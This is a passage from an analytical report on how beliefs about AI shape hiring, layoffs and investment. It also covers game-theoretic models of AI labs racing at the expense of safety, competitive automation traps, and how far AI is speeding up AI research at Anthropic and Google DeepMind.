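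Firms still wanted clerks after being told that software could do all of a clerk's core tasks. Some respondents said that clients want personal contact and that some clients still hand over a year's receipts in a box. Clerks were also scarce, with more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed clerk in 2023. In a trade with plenty of applicants and unregulated prices, the same information might well reduce hiring. The dismissal figure is odd for a profession so short of staff, and some respondents may have counted people they expected to leave anyway.

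Besides asking firms about their plans, Brüll and colleagues matched them to job advertisements from April to August 2025. They estimated that the information raised the chance of advertising a vacancy by 0.15 percentage points, from a base of 1.3%. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.19 to +0.50 points, which excludes a relative fall of more than about 15%. Four months is a short time, though, for a firm to reorganize its work.

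### Buying AI because rivals do

In late 2025, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 3,316 firms in twelve European Union countries for *Innovation without borders?*. They told half the firms how many similar firms had invested in AI, both in their own country and in Germany, France and Italy. Most had underestimated the number. The informed firms planned to put 10.1% of their next year's investment into AI, compared with 8.3% for the rest. For each additional percentage point of domestic rivals that a firm expected to invest in AI, it raised the share of its own investment planned for AI by 0.57 points. Expectations about foreign rivals had no clear effect.

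An earlier experiment in Italy had a different result for AI. Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025), in *The Innovation Race*, gave similar information to half of about 3,000 firms. The share planning to use robots rose from 37.6% to 44.3%. Plans to use AI hardly changed, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest effect.

Firms may copy rivals because they fear falling behind or because they take a rival's investment as a sign that the technology works. Baumann and colleagues found a stronger response in less concentrated markets, which suggests fear of competition. The Italian results pointed in the opposite direction, but not significantly. Either motive could lead firms to buy AI even if they do not believe it will take over most work.

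Menkhoff (2025), in *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, gave German firms information about AI's productivity gains and its use in their industry. A year later, firms were more likely to have adopted AI if the person who received the information had a lot of authority over decisions.

### What workers fear

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed 25,146 people in the United States in six quarterly rounds from December 2024 to March 2026. By late 2025, somewhat more than a third of workers used generative AI in their jobs. On average, workers put their chance of losing their job to it within two years at 20%. Answers varied widely, and 53% of those who didn't use AI at work put the chance below 5%. The average comes from the last round alone, because in earlier rounds only people who used AI at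 work were asked.

AI users were more worried than non-users, at 25% compared with 18%. Among workers in the same broad occupation and demographic group, ten more hours of use a week was associated with 3.2 points more fear. Of users with below-median fear, 48.5% used AI for writing, compared with 33.9% of more fearful users, who more often used it for programming and technology design. Hartley and colleagues suggest that people learn how replaceable they are by watching AI do the central parts of their jobs. But workers who already felt threatened may also have started using it more, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

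To see whether the fears matched events, the researchers compared occupations before and after the release of ChatGPT:

yₒₜ = αₒ + δₜ + β·(Dₒ·Postₜ) + εₒₜ

Here yₒₜ is an outcome such as the number of job advertisements in occupation o and month t. Lasting differences between occupations are captured by αₒ, whatever affected all occupations that month by δₜ, and the unexplained remainder by εₒₜ. Dₒ is the occupation's exposure to AI, and Postₜ is 1 from December 2022 and 0 before. The coefficient β measures how differently the outcome changed in more exposed occupations than in less exposed ones after ChatGPT's release.

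Occupations with predicted AI use ten points higher had 2.7% fewer job advertisements. Their monthly rate of moving from work into unemployment was 0.14 points higher, compared with a normal rate of about 1.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Hartley and colleagues conclude that the fears "are not borne out".

That conclusion is too strong. The data on job advertisements end in February 2025 and the data on unemployment in late 2025, while the workers surveyed in March 2026 were talking about the following two years. The margin of error is also wide. The share of workers becoming unemployed each month could have risen by up to 0.37 percentage points, which over two years would add up to almost 9% of the workers in such an occupation. When the researchers used Anthropic's measure of exposure instead, advertisements fell by a statistically significant 11%. They distrust that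 result because the measure reflects actual AI use, which may be highest where firms were already cutting costs. The study is good evidence that AI had not caused mass layoffs by 2025, which matches the employment record, but it can't be used to test forecasts for 2028.

### What executives expect

Executives mostly expect AI to cause small job cuts. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed senior managers at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. More than 90% said AI had not affected employment at their firm in the past three years. On average, the managers expected it to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. American employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

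Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, found similar results among 734 American finance chiefs and other financial executives. Their answers imply about 502,000 fewer jobs in 2026 because of AI, less than 0.4% of the workforce, with large firms cutting staff and small ones adding them. When asked which roles AI would replace, half said none and 44% named at least some. The median large firm planned to spend $258 per employee on AI in 2026, far less than 1% of a typical American salary, which suggests that such firms did not expect to replace most of their staff soon.

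The results of other surveys vary widely because their questions differ. The consulting firm KPMG found that 9% of chief executives of large American companies planned to cut jobs because of AI in 2026, while 55% expected to hire more, according to Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived* reports that in a survey by another consulting firm, Mercer, 99% of chief executives expected AI and automation to lead to at least some job cuts within two years. That figure would include a chief executive who expected to replace only five people out of 10,000.

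These figures are executives' own answers, and such answers have been unreliable. In 2025, 32% of respondents to a McKinsey survey expected AI to reduce their organization's headcount within a year, but only 14% said in 2026 that it had, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026). The share expecting cuts over the next year still rose to 39%.

### Cutting jobs before AI can do them

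In January 2026, Davenport and Srinivasan (2026), who had surveyed more than 1,000 executives the month before, reported in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI’s Potential—Not Its Performance* that firms were reducing headcount in anticipation of what AI might soon do. Faisal Hoque's *AI Transformation Requires Redesigning Work, Not Cutting Roles* gives figures that seem to come from the same survey: 60% of organizations had laid people off or reduced hiring and linked this to AI, but only 2% had made large cuts based on AI they had already put to use. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the 60% includes small cuts and slower hiring while the 2% counts only large cuts.

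In the best-known case, the payments company Block eliminated nearly half of its workforce in February 2026, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, presented the cuts as a bet on where AI was heading. Procter & Gamble plans to use automation to shrink its supply-chain staff by 20–30% by 2030, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).

Expecting AI to automate a job can stop a firm from hiring long before it would justify a layoff. Suppose training a graduate costs $30,000, and the graduate then brings in $15,000 a year more than their pay for three years. Hiring gains the firm $15,000. If the firm sees a 50% chance that AI will take over the job after the first year, the expected return falls from $45,000 to $30,000 and the gain disappears. The firm would still keep a graduate it had already trained, because that graduate brings in more than their pay. This may partly explain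 why employment has weakened among beginners while experienced workers have mostly kept their jobs.

Cutting jobs early can also backfire. A researcher wrote in Fortune (2026) that layoffs made in the name of AI turn staff against the technology and cancel out the expected productivity gain. The researcher and colleagues had analyzed millions of employee reviews and hundreds of AI investments and layoff announcements.

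### AI as an excuse

A company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it is modernizing. Dorsey himself said that some of Block's cuts were due to hiring too many people during the pandemic. Among the 1,200 large companies in one global share index, 83% had fewer staff in January 2026 than a year earlier, and S&P Global concludes that AI alone can't explain reductions this large. Angelo (2026) reports that in a survey of 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, by the research firm Gartner, 80% of the companies had reduced their workforce, but those that did earned no higher return. This result is consistent with companies using AI as an excuse, but also with companies sincerely overestimating it.

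Employers say different things about AI to different audiences. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 75,321 announced layoffs in the United States in November 2026 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). Companies attributed 28% of these to AI, according to *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (Inland News Today, 2026). The AI share was only about 3% in October, so a few big announcements may drive the monthly figures. From January to November, companies attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, less than 0.1% of the labor force.

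New York's official layoff notices give the opposite impression. Since March 2025, the form has asked employers whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to a mass layoff. More than 160 companies, including Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, filed notices in roughly the first year, and none said yes, according to HR Grapevine's *WARN filings* (2026). The National Law Review suggests that either AI wasn't contributing to these layoffs or employers weren't reporting it. An employer that says yes must name the technology and may attract bad publicity, so the lack of yes answers is weak evidence that AI played no part. But it does show that companies that talk about AI to investors don't always name it as a cause when the state asks.

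Proving that a particular company used AI as an excuse for job cuts would require evidence of its motives. Researchers could get closer by checking whether companies that blamed AI had weak sales beforehand, whether they had bought the AI they blamed, and whether they later refilled the jobs.

### Training and careers

If people expect machines to take over their work, they might retrain or choose a different career. Brüll and colleagues cite two experiments on workers that produced conflicting results. Lergetporer and colleagues (2023) found that workers, like employers, underestimate how automatable their jobs are, and that correcting workers' beliefs raised their willingness to train by about five points. Golin and Rauh (2022) found that information about automation increased support for redistribution but had little effect on plans to retrain.

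The tax advisors mostly planned to adapt within their profession. The information raised their average estimate of the chance that they would change occupation from 11% to about 12.3%. Their firms' plans for specialized training, such as technical courses, showed the clearest increase, while plans for general education barely changed.

There is less evidence about young people. In a study by Resnjanskij and colleagues (2023), also cited by Brüll and colleagues, disadvantaged teenagers who had mentors tended to aim for occupations with a lower risk of automation. The mentoring caused that change, so the result is not evidence that fear of automation alters what people study. These studies also measured intentions or aspirations. Enrollment records would be better evidence, although wages and fees also affect student numbers.

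### From tax clerks to nearly all work

The tax experiment changed beliefs about what existing technology could do in one profession by an average of at most 13 points. None of the experiments persuaded employers that machines would soon do almost all paid work, so their results can't simply be extrapolated to employers who believe that. A firm that thinks software can do half of a clerk's tasks may give the clerk twice as many clients, but it would have no such reason to keep the clerk if it thought software could do the whole job, including talking with clients. It might also wonder why its clients would still need a tax firm.

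## Game theory of competing to automate

Labs would compete to be the first to build AI that could do nearly all work, and employers would compete to replace their staff with it. In models of both contests, competitors can all end up worse off even when each makes its best move. These results follow from assumed beliefs, such as the belief that the first lab to succeed will win almost everything. The models are not evidence that anyone holds those beliefs.

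### Giving up safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

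A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team builds a working AI, the payoff is 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams and ranges from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have e = 1 and μ = 1, and neither knows how capable either team is. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. But a team that cuts its safety to 0.9 raises its chance of winning to 59.5% and its expected payoff to about 0.54. The other team has the same incentive, so both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where moving to 0.4 or 0.6 would lower a team's payoff from 0.25 to about 0.24. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team's expected payoff is half what it would be if both had stayed completely safe.

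The general result comes from balancing two small effects. If n teams all have safety level s and one of them cuts its own by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s·e. But the cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when

s = μ/(e·n),

and teams choose complete safety if this comes to 1 or more.

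The danger also depends on what the teams know about capabilities. These are the chances of disaster that Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
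| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because a team that is unlikely to win has less to lose by being reckless. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than precautions. The winner among many teams is then usually so capable that it doesn't need to take risks. Less enmity between teams reduces the danger, as does technology that rewards skill more than risk-taking.

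More surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know nothing about capabilities. Suppose instead that e is 1 and everyone knows that one team's capability is 0.9 and the other's is 0.6. The leader can set its safety level no higher than 0.3 without risking defeat. Its score is then 0.6, which the other team could match only by giving up all precautions. If the gap in capability were 0.05, the leader would have to accept a 95% chance of disaster.

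### When rivals can watch and respond

Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose their safety level once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms speed up, slow down or pause at any time and respond to each other. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a lower rate β. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed g, where 1 is the fastest that a firm can develop AI. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If this risk has a constant rate λ, firms that start level with safety behave as follows:

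- When λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and permanent restraint is not.
- When λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, there are two stable outcomes. Both firms race, or both advance only as fast as safety does.
- When λ is above (1 − g)α, restraint is stable and a race at full speed is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. A greater danger makes restraint easier, because a firm that races puts its own profits at risk. Faster safety research also helps, and raising g to 0.9 lowers the cutoffs to 0.1 and 0.2. Between the cutoffs, both firms would be better off holding back, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone. This is a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma, since a firm that expects its rival to hold back has no reason to race.

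Here, information makes restraint easier. If safe development runs at half of full speed and a firm can hide its progress for six months, a firm that cheats gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival reacts. Between the cutoffs, restraint can therefore break down if progress stays hidden for too long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as METR, could help rivals detect cheating sooner. These firms can use information to catch cheating, whereas teams in the 2013 model could use it only to decide how much to gamble. Real labs make many decisions and watch each other's releases, so the newer result is probably the better guide.

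Transparency doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), stopping is permanent, and each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, both firms race until disaster is certain. If trust is moderate, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. Faster detection can at first make early stopping harder to sustain, because a firm can wait to see its rival stop before stopping itself, but very fast detection makes early stopping stable again.

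### How hard three labs would race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, put numbers on a race between labs. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab ruins them all, but a lab that arrives early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. Gan measures the total danger by the cumulative hazard H, which adds up the monthly rates of danger over the race. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H), so an H of 1.39 means a 75% chance. A racing lab will accept another month of delay only if it reduces H by at least

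N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π.

N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate. κ measures how much arriving a month earlier improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. Labs choosing a common speed would accept a month's delay if it reduced H by only r, since a shared delay doesn't change who wins. With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, racing labs require H to fall by about 0.083 for each month of delay, 33 times as much as they would if they chose a common speed. If the chance of catastrophe started at 75%, that fall would lower it by about 2 percentage points.

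Gan applied this to the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every field:

| Situation | Computing power used for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
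| Three labs race, but arriving early matters half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three labs choose separately, but arriving early brings no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| All labs follow a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures depend on assumptions and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose κ so that three racing labs would spend half of their computing power on research. The model therefore shows how much the prize would have to matter to explain such a race, but not whether it matters that much. When Gan instead assumed a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a common rule lowered it to about 4%, and the contest for the prize explained less of the difference.

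One lab's restraint reduces the chance of catastrophe much less than a common rule does. If one of the three drops to 0.06%, the others slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57%. Requiring more safety work without limiting speed also helps only a little. If every lab raises its share of computing power for safety from 5% to 25%, the labs race harder and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would bring it down to about 4%. Gan therefore expects the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but no speed limit, not to slow the race.

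Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about restraint by a single company. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of them work, their model implies that rivals should slow down if one company convincingly commits to caution. In Gan's model, rivals can speed up in response to a small slowdown if the prize is small compared with what each lab would keep anyway. So whether a single cautious company helps depends on the size of the prize, which nobody knows.

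Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that, with enough competitors, labs race even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the lab that builds it if there is no catastrophe, a catastrophe is worth −300 to every lab, and the risk is 30% whoever builds it. Building AGI is then worth −20 on average, but letting a rival build it is worth −90. A chief executive in this position could sincerely call for regulation while investing as fast as possible. In this model, giving each lab more computing power and staff speeds up the race, but below the critical number of competitors it also reduces the risk, because labs use some of these resources for safety. A limit on chips could therefore increase the risk if only a few labs were competing.

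People may not make calculations like these. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development immediately brought faster progress and more money, but it added to a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The data did not support an effect of risk level in the planned comparison, or a role for participants' general attitude to risk. Early habits, the opponent's behavior and fear of falling behind seemed to explain participants' choices better.

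The result may not apply to races that risk a disaster for everyone, because the participants risked only their own winnings. The rules may also matter. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a closely related game in which only the winner can lose money through accumulated risk, so a player who is sure to lose can be reckless without losing money.

### When the winner's lead is smaller

Most arguments for racing assume that the winner gains a great deal and keeps it. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a key issue is whether a technological lead would bring a decisive advantage. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) leaves this question open in a model where two states can either race toward superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. A safe win is worth 1, the winner's advantage W runs from 0 (none)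 to 1 (winner-take-all), and C is the loss from a catastrophe.

The answer depends on W. In a simplified version with two equal states, a state racing alone always wins, the loser gets 1 − W, and each state that races has a separate 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Each state's expected payoff is 1 − W/2 if both pause, while a state that races alone has an expected payoff of 0.85 − 0.15C. With W = 1, a state gains by breaking a mutual pause if C is below about 2.3, and by joining a race the other state has already started if C is below about 2.8.

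| Winner's advantage (W) | Only racing is stable | Racing and pausing are both stable | Only pausing is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C below 2.3 | C from 2.3 to 2.8 | C above 2.8 |
| 0.7 | C below 1.3 | C from 1.3 to 1.7 | C above 1.7 |
| 0.3 | Never | C below 0.15 | C above 0.15 |

If a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good (C = 1), the states race when the loser gets little but pause when the loser gets most of what the winner gets. In the full model of Roussel and colleagues, one state can also be ahead, and it may prefer to pause while the weaker state races to overtake it.

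*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more bleakly, that only the fear of coming second affects each side's decision to race, because a catastrophe would do the same harm to both sides whoever caused it. This is right if a second racer adds nothing to the risk. In the simplified example, a second racer raises the risk from 15% to about 28%, so a large enough C makes the second state stay out.

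Racing can also raise the risk. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that faster development leaves less time to study systems at each level of capability, and that competition draws researchers away from safety. If these effects doubled the risk of racing alone from 15% to 30%, breaking a pause in the winner-take-all case would be worthwhile only if C were below about 0.7, instead of 2.3.

The think tank RAND also compared the perceived gains from being first with the perceived risks in a model, and suggests that incentives will continue to favor acceleration. This is compatible with the work of Roussel and colleagues, who likewise stress that states act on perceived dangers. The two models differ less on the logic of racing than on whether leaders are, or soon will be, frightened enough to stop.

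Quick copying also weakens the case for racing. If every lab published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, because each lab's research would advance them all. In Gan's model, labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule without any agreement. Real publication would work less well because it comes late, labs would keep some results private, and rivals abroad could use the rest. A lab that hopes to win also has no reason to publish. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) adds that firms may delay entering a market to learn from their rivals' experiments. Being second can then be an advantage, though a large enough reward for being first still leads firms to release AI too early.

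### Firms that lay off each other's customers

Employers who use AI face a different problem, because one firm's workers are another firm's customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model an industry of N identical firms. Automating a task saves a firm s, which is the wage minus the cost of the AI. It also reduces spending on the industry's products by

ℓ = λ·(1 − η)·w.

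Here w is the wage, λ is the share of income that workers spend on these products, and η is the share of lost pay that new jobs or benefits replace. The firms divide the market equally, so a firm that automates a task keeps the whole saving but bears only ℓ/N of the lost sales.

Suppose the wage is 1, the saving is 0.3, the demand loss is 0.6 and there are five firms. The demand loss would be 0.6 if, for example, workers spent 75% of their income in the industry and recovered 20% of their lost pay. A firm that automates a task saves 0.3 and loses 0.12 in sales, so it gains 0.18. The other four firms lose 0.48 between them. If every task is equally easy to automate, a firm's profit changes by these amounts per task:

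| | The other four keep their staff | The other four automate |
|---|---|---|
| The firm keeps its staff | 0 | −0.48 |
| The firm automates | +0.18 | −0.30 |

Each firm does better by automating, regardless of what the others do, but if all five automate, they all lose 0.30. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so each firm still has an incentive to automate even if it foresees the loss.

In practice, some tasks are harder to automate than others. If a is the share of tasks that a firm automates, let the cost of fitting AI into its work be k·a²/2 per task position, so that each further task costs more. A firm then stops when s − ℓ/N − k·a = 0, and firms acting together would stop when s − ℓ − k·a = 0. This gives

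a firm's own choice = (s − ℓ/N)/k,

best choice for all firms = (s − ℓ)/k,

gap = ℓ·(1 − 1/N)/k.

The formula for the gap applies only when both choices lie between 0 and 1. In the example, the saving is smaller than the demand loss, so the best choice for all firms together is no automation. The gap therefore equals the share of tasks each firm chooses to automate, which is 18% when k = 1.

More competition widens the gap because each firm bears a smaller share of the damage it causes. In this example, two firms would automate nothing. Three firms would each automate 10% of tasks, ten would each automate 24%, and a very large number would approach 30%, while the best rate for all of them would remain zero. AI that also raises output makes matters worse because each firm expects to take customers from the others, but they can't all succeed.

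### Taxes, agreements and basic income

The remedy that works fully in the model is a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss it causes other firms, ℓ·(1 − 1/N). Suppose new jobs and benefits replaced more of workers' pay, so that the demand loss ℓ was only 0.2. Each of the five firms would automate 26% of tasks, while 10% would be best for all of them. A tax of 0.16 per task would reduce automation to 10%. However, governments would have to measure how much each firm had automated, and firms might move the work abroad if only one country had the tax.

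A universal basic income would support people but leave the gap unchanged. Everyone receives it whether or not they lose their job, so each layoff would reduce spending by as much as before. A tax on profits wouldn't change the gap either, since it takes the same share of profit whatever a firm decides. Payments only to people who lose their jobs would narrow the gap because they replace lost spending. Giving workers a share of profits would also narrow it.

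Agreements between firms not to automate are hard to sustain without enforcement, because each member could gain by cheating. If three of the five firms made a binding agreement, they would count 0.36 of the 0.6 demand loss as their own. This exceeds the saving of 0.3, so they would stop automating, but the other two would continue. Labs that fear a catastrophe may find restraint easier, because there are fewer of them and a lab that cheats endangers its own future profits, whereas an employer that cheats bears only a small part of the lost spending it causes.

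### Whether the lost spending comes back

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas first assume that firms' owners spend none of their gains in the industry. If owners spent enough of the savings, automation would no longer reduce demand. In the main example, they would have to spend twice what they saved, which is impossible. With a demand loss of 0.2, spending two thirds of the savings would be enough. In a whole economy, money that owners don't spend can also finance investment, such as building data centers, which gives other people income.

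If automation eventually moved people into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little rather than too much, because each would capture only part of the extra demand it created. Falling wages could also slow automation. If the wage in the main example fell by a fifth, to 0.8, while the cost of AI stayed at 0.7, automating would save only 0.1. Five firms would then automate almost nothing, and workers would keep their jobs at the lower wage.

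The assumption that workers spend much of their income in their own industry also matters. Software engineers buy little software, so if every software company replaced them, most of the lost sales would fall on shops, landlords and restaurants. Software companies would gain little by agreeing to automate less, and their agreement would do almost nothing about the wider loss. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that counting several industries makes the problem larger and harder for firms to solve by themselves.

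The claim that both workers and owners lose refers to money. In the basic model, firms produce the same quantity of goods however many people they dismiss, and weaker demand lowers the price. Customers whose income comes from elsewhere gain from the cheaper goods, but the calculation of losses leaves out their gain. The model gives a good reason to worry about the speed of layoffs, but a weaker reason to think that rapid automation would make society as a whole poorer.

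Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that the clearest sign of the trap would be mass layoffs together with falling profits, and that layoffs have not yet reached that scale. The German tax firms in the earlier experiment expected higher profits when they learned how much software could do. The basic model also implies that a firm's best level of automation doesn't depend on its rivals' choices, but European firms planned to invest more in AI when they thought their domestic rivals were investing.

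### Who keeps the gains

The price of AI links competition between employers to competition between labs. In the main example with equally easy tasks, an employer will automate as long as the AI costs less than 0.88 of the wage, because automating also loses it sales worth 0.12 of the wage. A lab with no rivals could charge almost that 0.88. With a hundred employers instead of five, the limit would rise above 0.99, so more competition between employers lets a dominant lab charge more.

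If competition between labs pushed the price down instead, employers that faced little competition would keep the savings. Otherwise, customers would get most of the savings through lower prices.

A lab that expects to keep little of the gain has much less reason to race. In Gan's model, halving the prize's share of the industry's value led three racing labs to cut their research from 50% of computing power to 8%, and the chance of catastrophe fell from 75% to 49%. But expecting to keep little also gives labs a reason to stop rivals from copying them, tie customers to their products or merge. If these efforts succeeded, the prize would grow again, and so would the reason to race.

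## How the companies have competed

If a lab can keep its profits only while it leads, it needs a way to stay ahead. Many people at the frontier labs think having AI do their research (recursive self-improvement) would provide one. It could also bring near-total automation sooner, because a lab that improved its models faster could extend them to other kinds of work faster.

### Automating AI research first

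Suppose two labs are equally advanced and each makes a year of progress each year. One automates its research after a year, and the other does so a year later. If automation doubles the speed of research, the first lab ends up ahead by a year of work at the original pace. If it makes research ten times as fast, the lead is nine years, and the second lab can close it only by copying or by finding a faster method. But if slow experiments and scarce chips limit the gain to 20%, the lead is only about ten weeks. How much a lab gains by automating first therefore depends on the size of the speed-up, and the labs' own figures give very different impressions of that.

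In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay that Kahn (2026) discussed in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. In it, he wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation by itself. Anthropic has since reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that daily code contributions per engineer in the third quarter were more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), which drew on a securities filing. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

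Anthropic has also tested Claude's research judgment, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. At difficult points in real research sessions, Claude's choice of the next step was as good as the human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. Choosing the next step is a large part of research, so these results bear more directly on the strategy than the amount of code Claude writes. However, people are most likely to choose badly at difficult points, so Claude might compare less well at ordinary ones.

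Anthropic's estimate of the overall effect is much more modest. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company said AI had significantly sped up its research, but it did not yet believe AI had doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

Google DeepMind reported even less. In its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the company found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although it was automating some parts of the work. It attributed the model's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Yet on November 29 Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*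 (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models in the previous seven weeks.

Both statements can be true, because AI may have helped with each model without making the whole process much faster, and three of the four models came out after the first statement. According to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), Kavukcuoglu also did not claim that the process runs by itself. But the incentives differ too, since a safety report that found rapid self-improvement would invite calls for stronger precautions, while an executive giving an interview has reason to present the company as a leader in the race. The report is probably the better evidence, because Google examined the whole research process for it, whereas "major factor" is vague.

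### Why more code doesn't mean faster research

Google's code figures look similar to Anthropic's. The News International reports that the share of code changes with about 75% AI involvement rose from 44% in April to 91% in September, but that people still had to repeatedly guide or contribute to about 88% of changes. A lab can therefore have AI write nearly all of its code without its research becoming much faster.

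A standard formula from computer science, known as Amdahl's law, explains how:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k).

Here p is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and k is how many times faster that part becomes. If writing code took 40% of a researcher's time and AI made it 45 times faster, research would be only about 1.6 times faster. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, research would be at most 1.67 times faster, because the other 60% of the work would take as long as before.

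The 26% of work that Claude leads would raise total output by about 35% if people did the remaining 74% no faster than before and all the work were equally valuable. The real effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller if it leads the less important projects. Anthropic based the 26% figure on its own models' ratings of who was leading, which might be wrong.

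Asking staff how much AI helps them has different problems. Anthropic began doing this with a survey of 132 engineers and researchers (Anthropic, 2025). In a later survey of 130 employees, the estimate was a fourfold boost, which Anthropic thought somewhat too high, according to Tokenfeed. It also thought an eightfold rise in code output "almost certainly" overstated the true gain.

METR examined these problems in a survey published in May 2026. Between February and April it questioned 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median worker reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

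The two measures differ because people take on extra tasks once AI makes them easy. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and spends one of those hours having AI build a data dashboard that would have taken 41 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 80 hours, so the researcher can truthfully report working twice as fast. But if the dashboard is worth no more than an ordinary hour's work, the researcher has produced no more value than in a week without AI. A lab that wants to know whether it's pulling ahead of its rivals needs to measure the increase in value.

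Even the estimates of value may be too high. In an earlier METR study, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the new survey. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could inspect the public work of two, and concluded that both had overstated their gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

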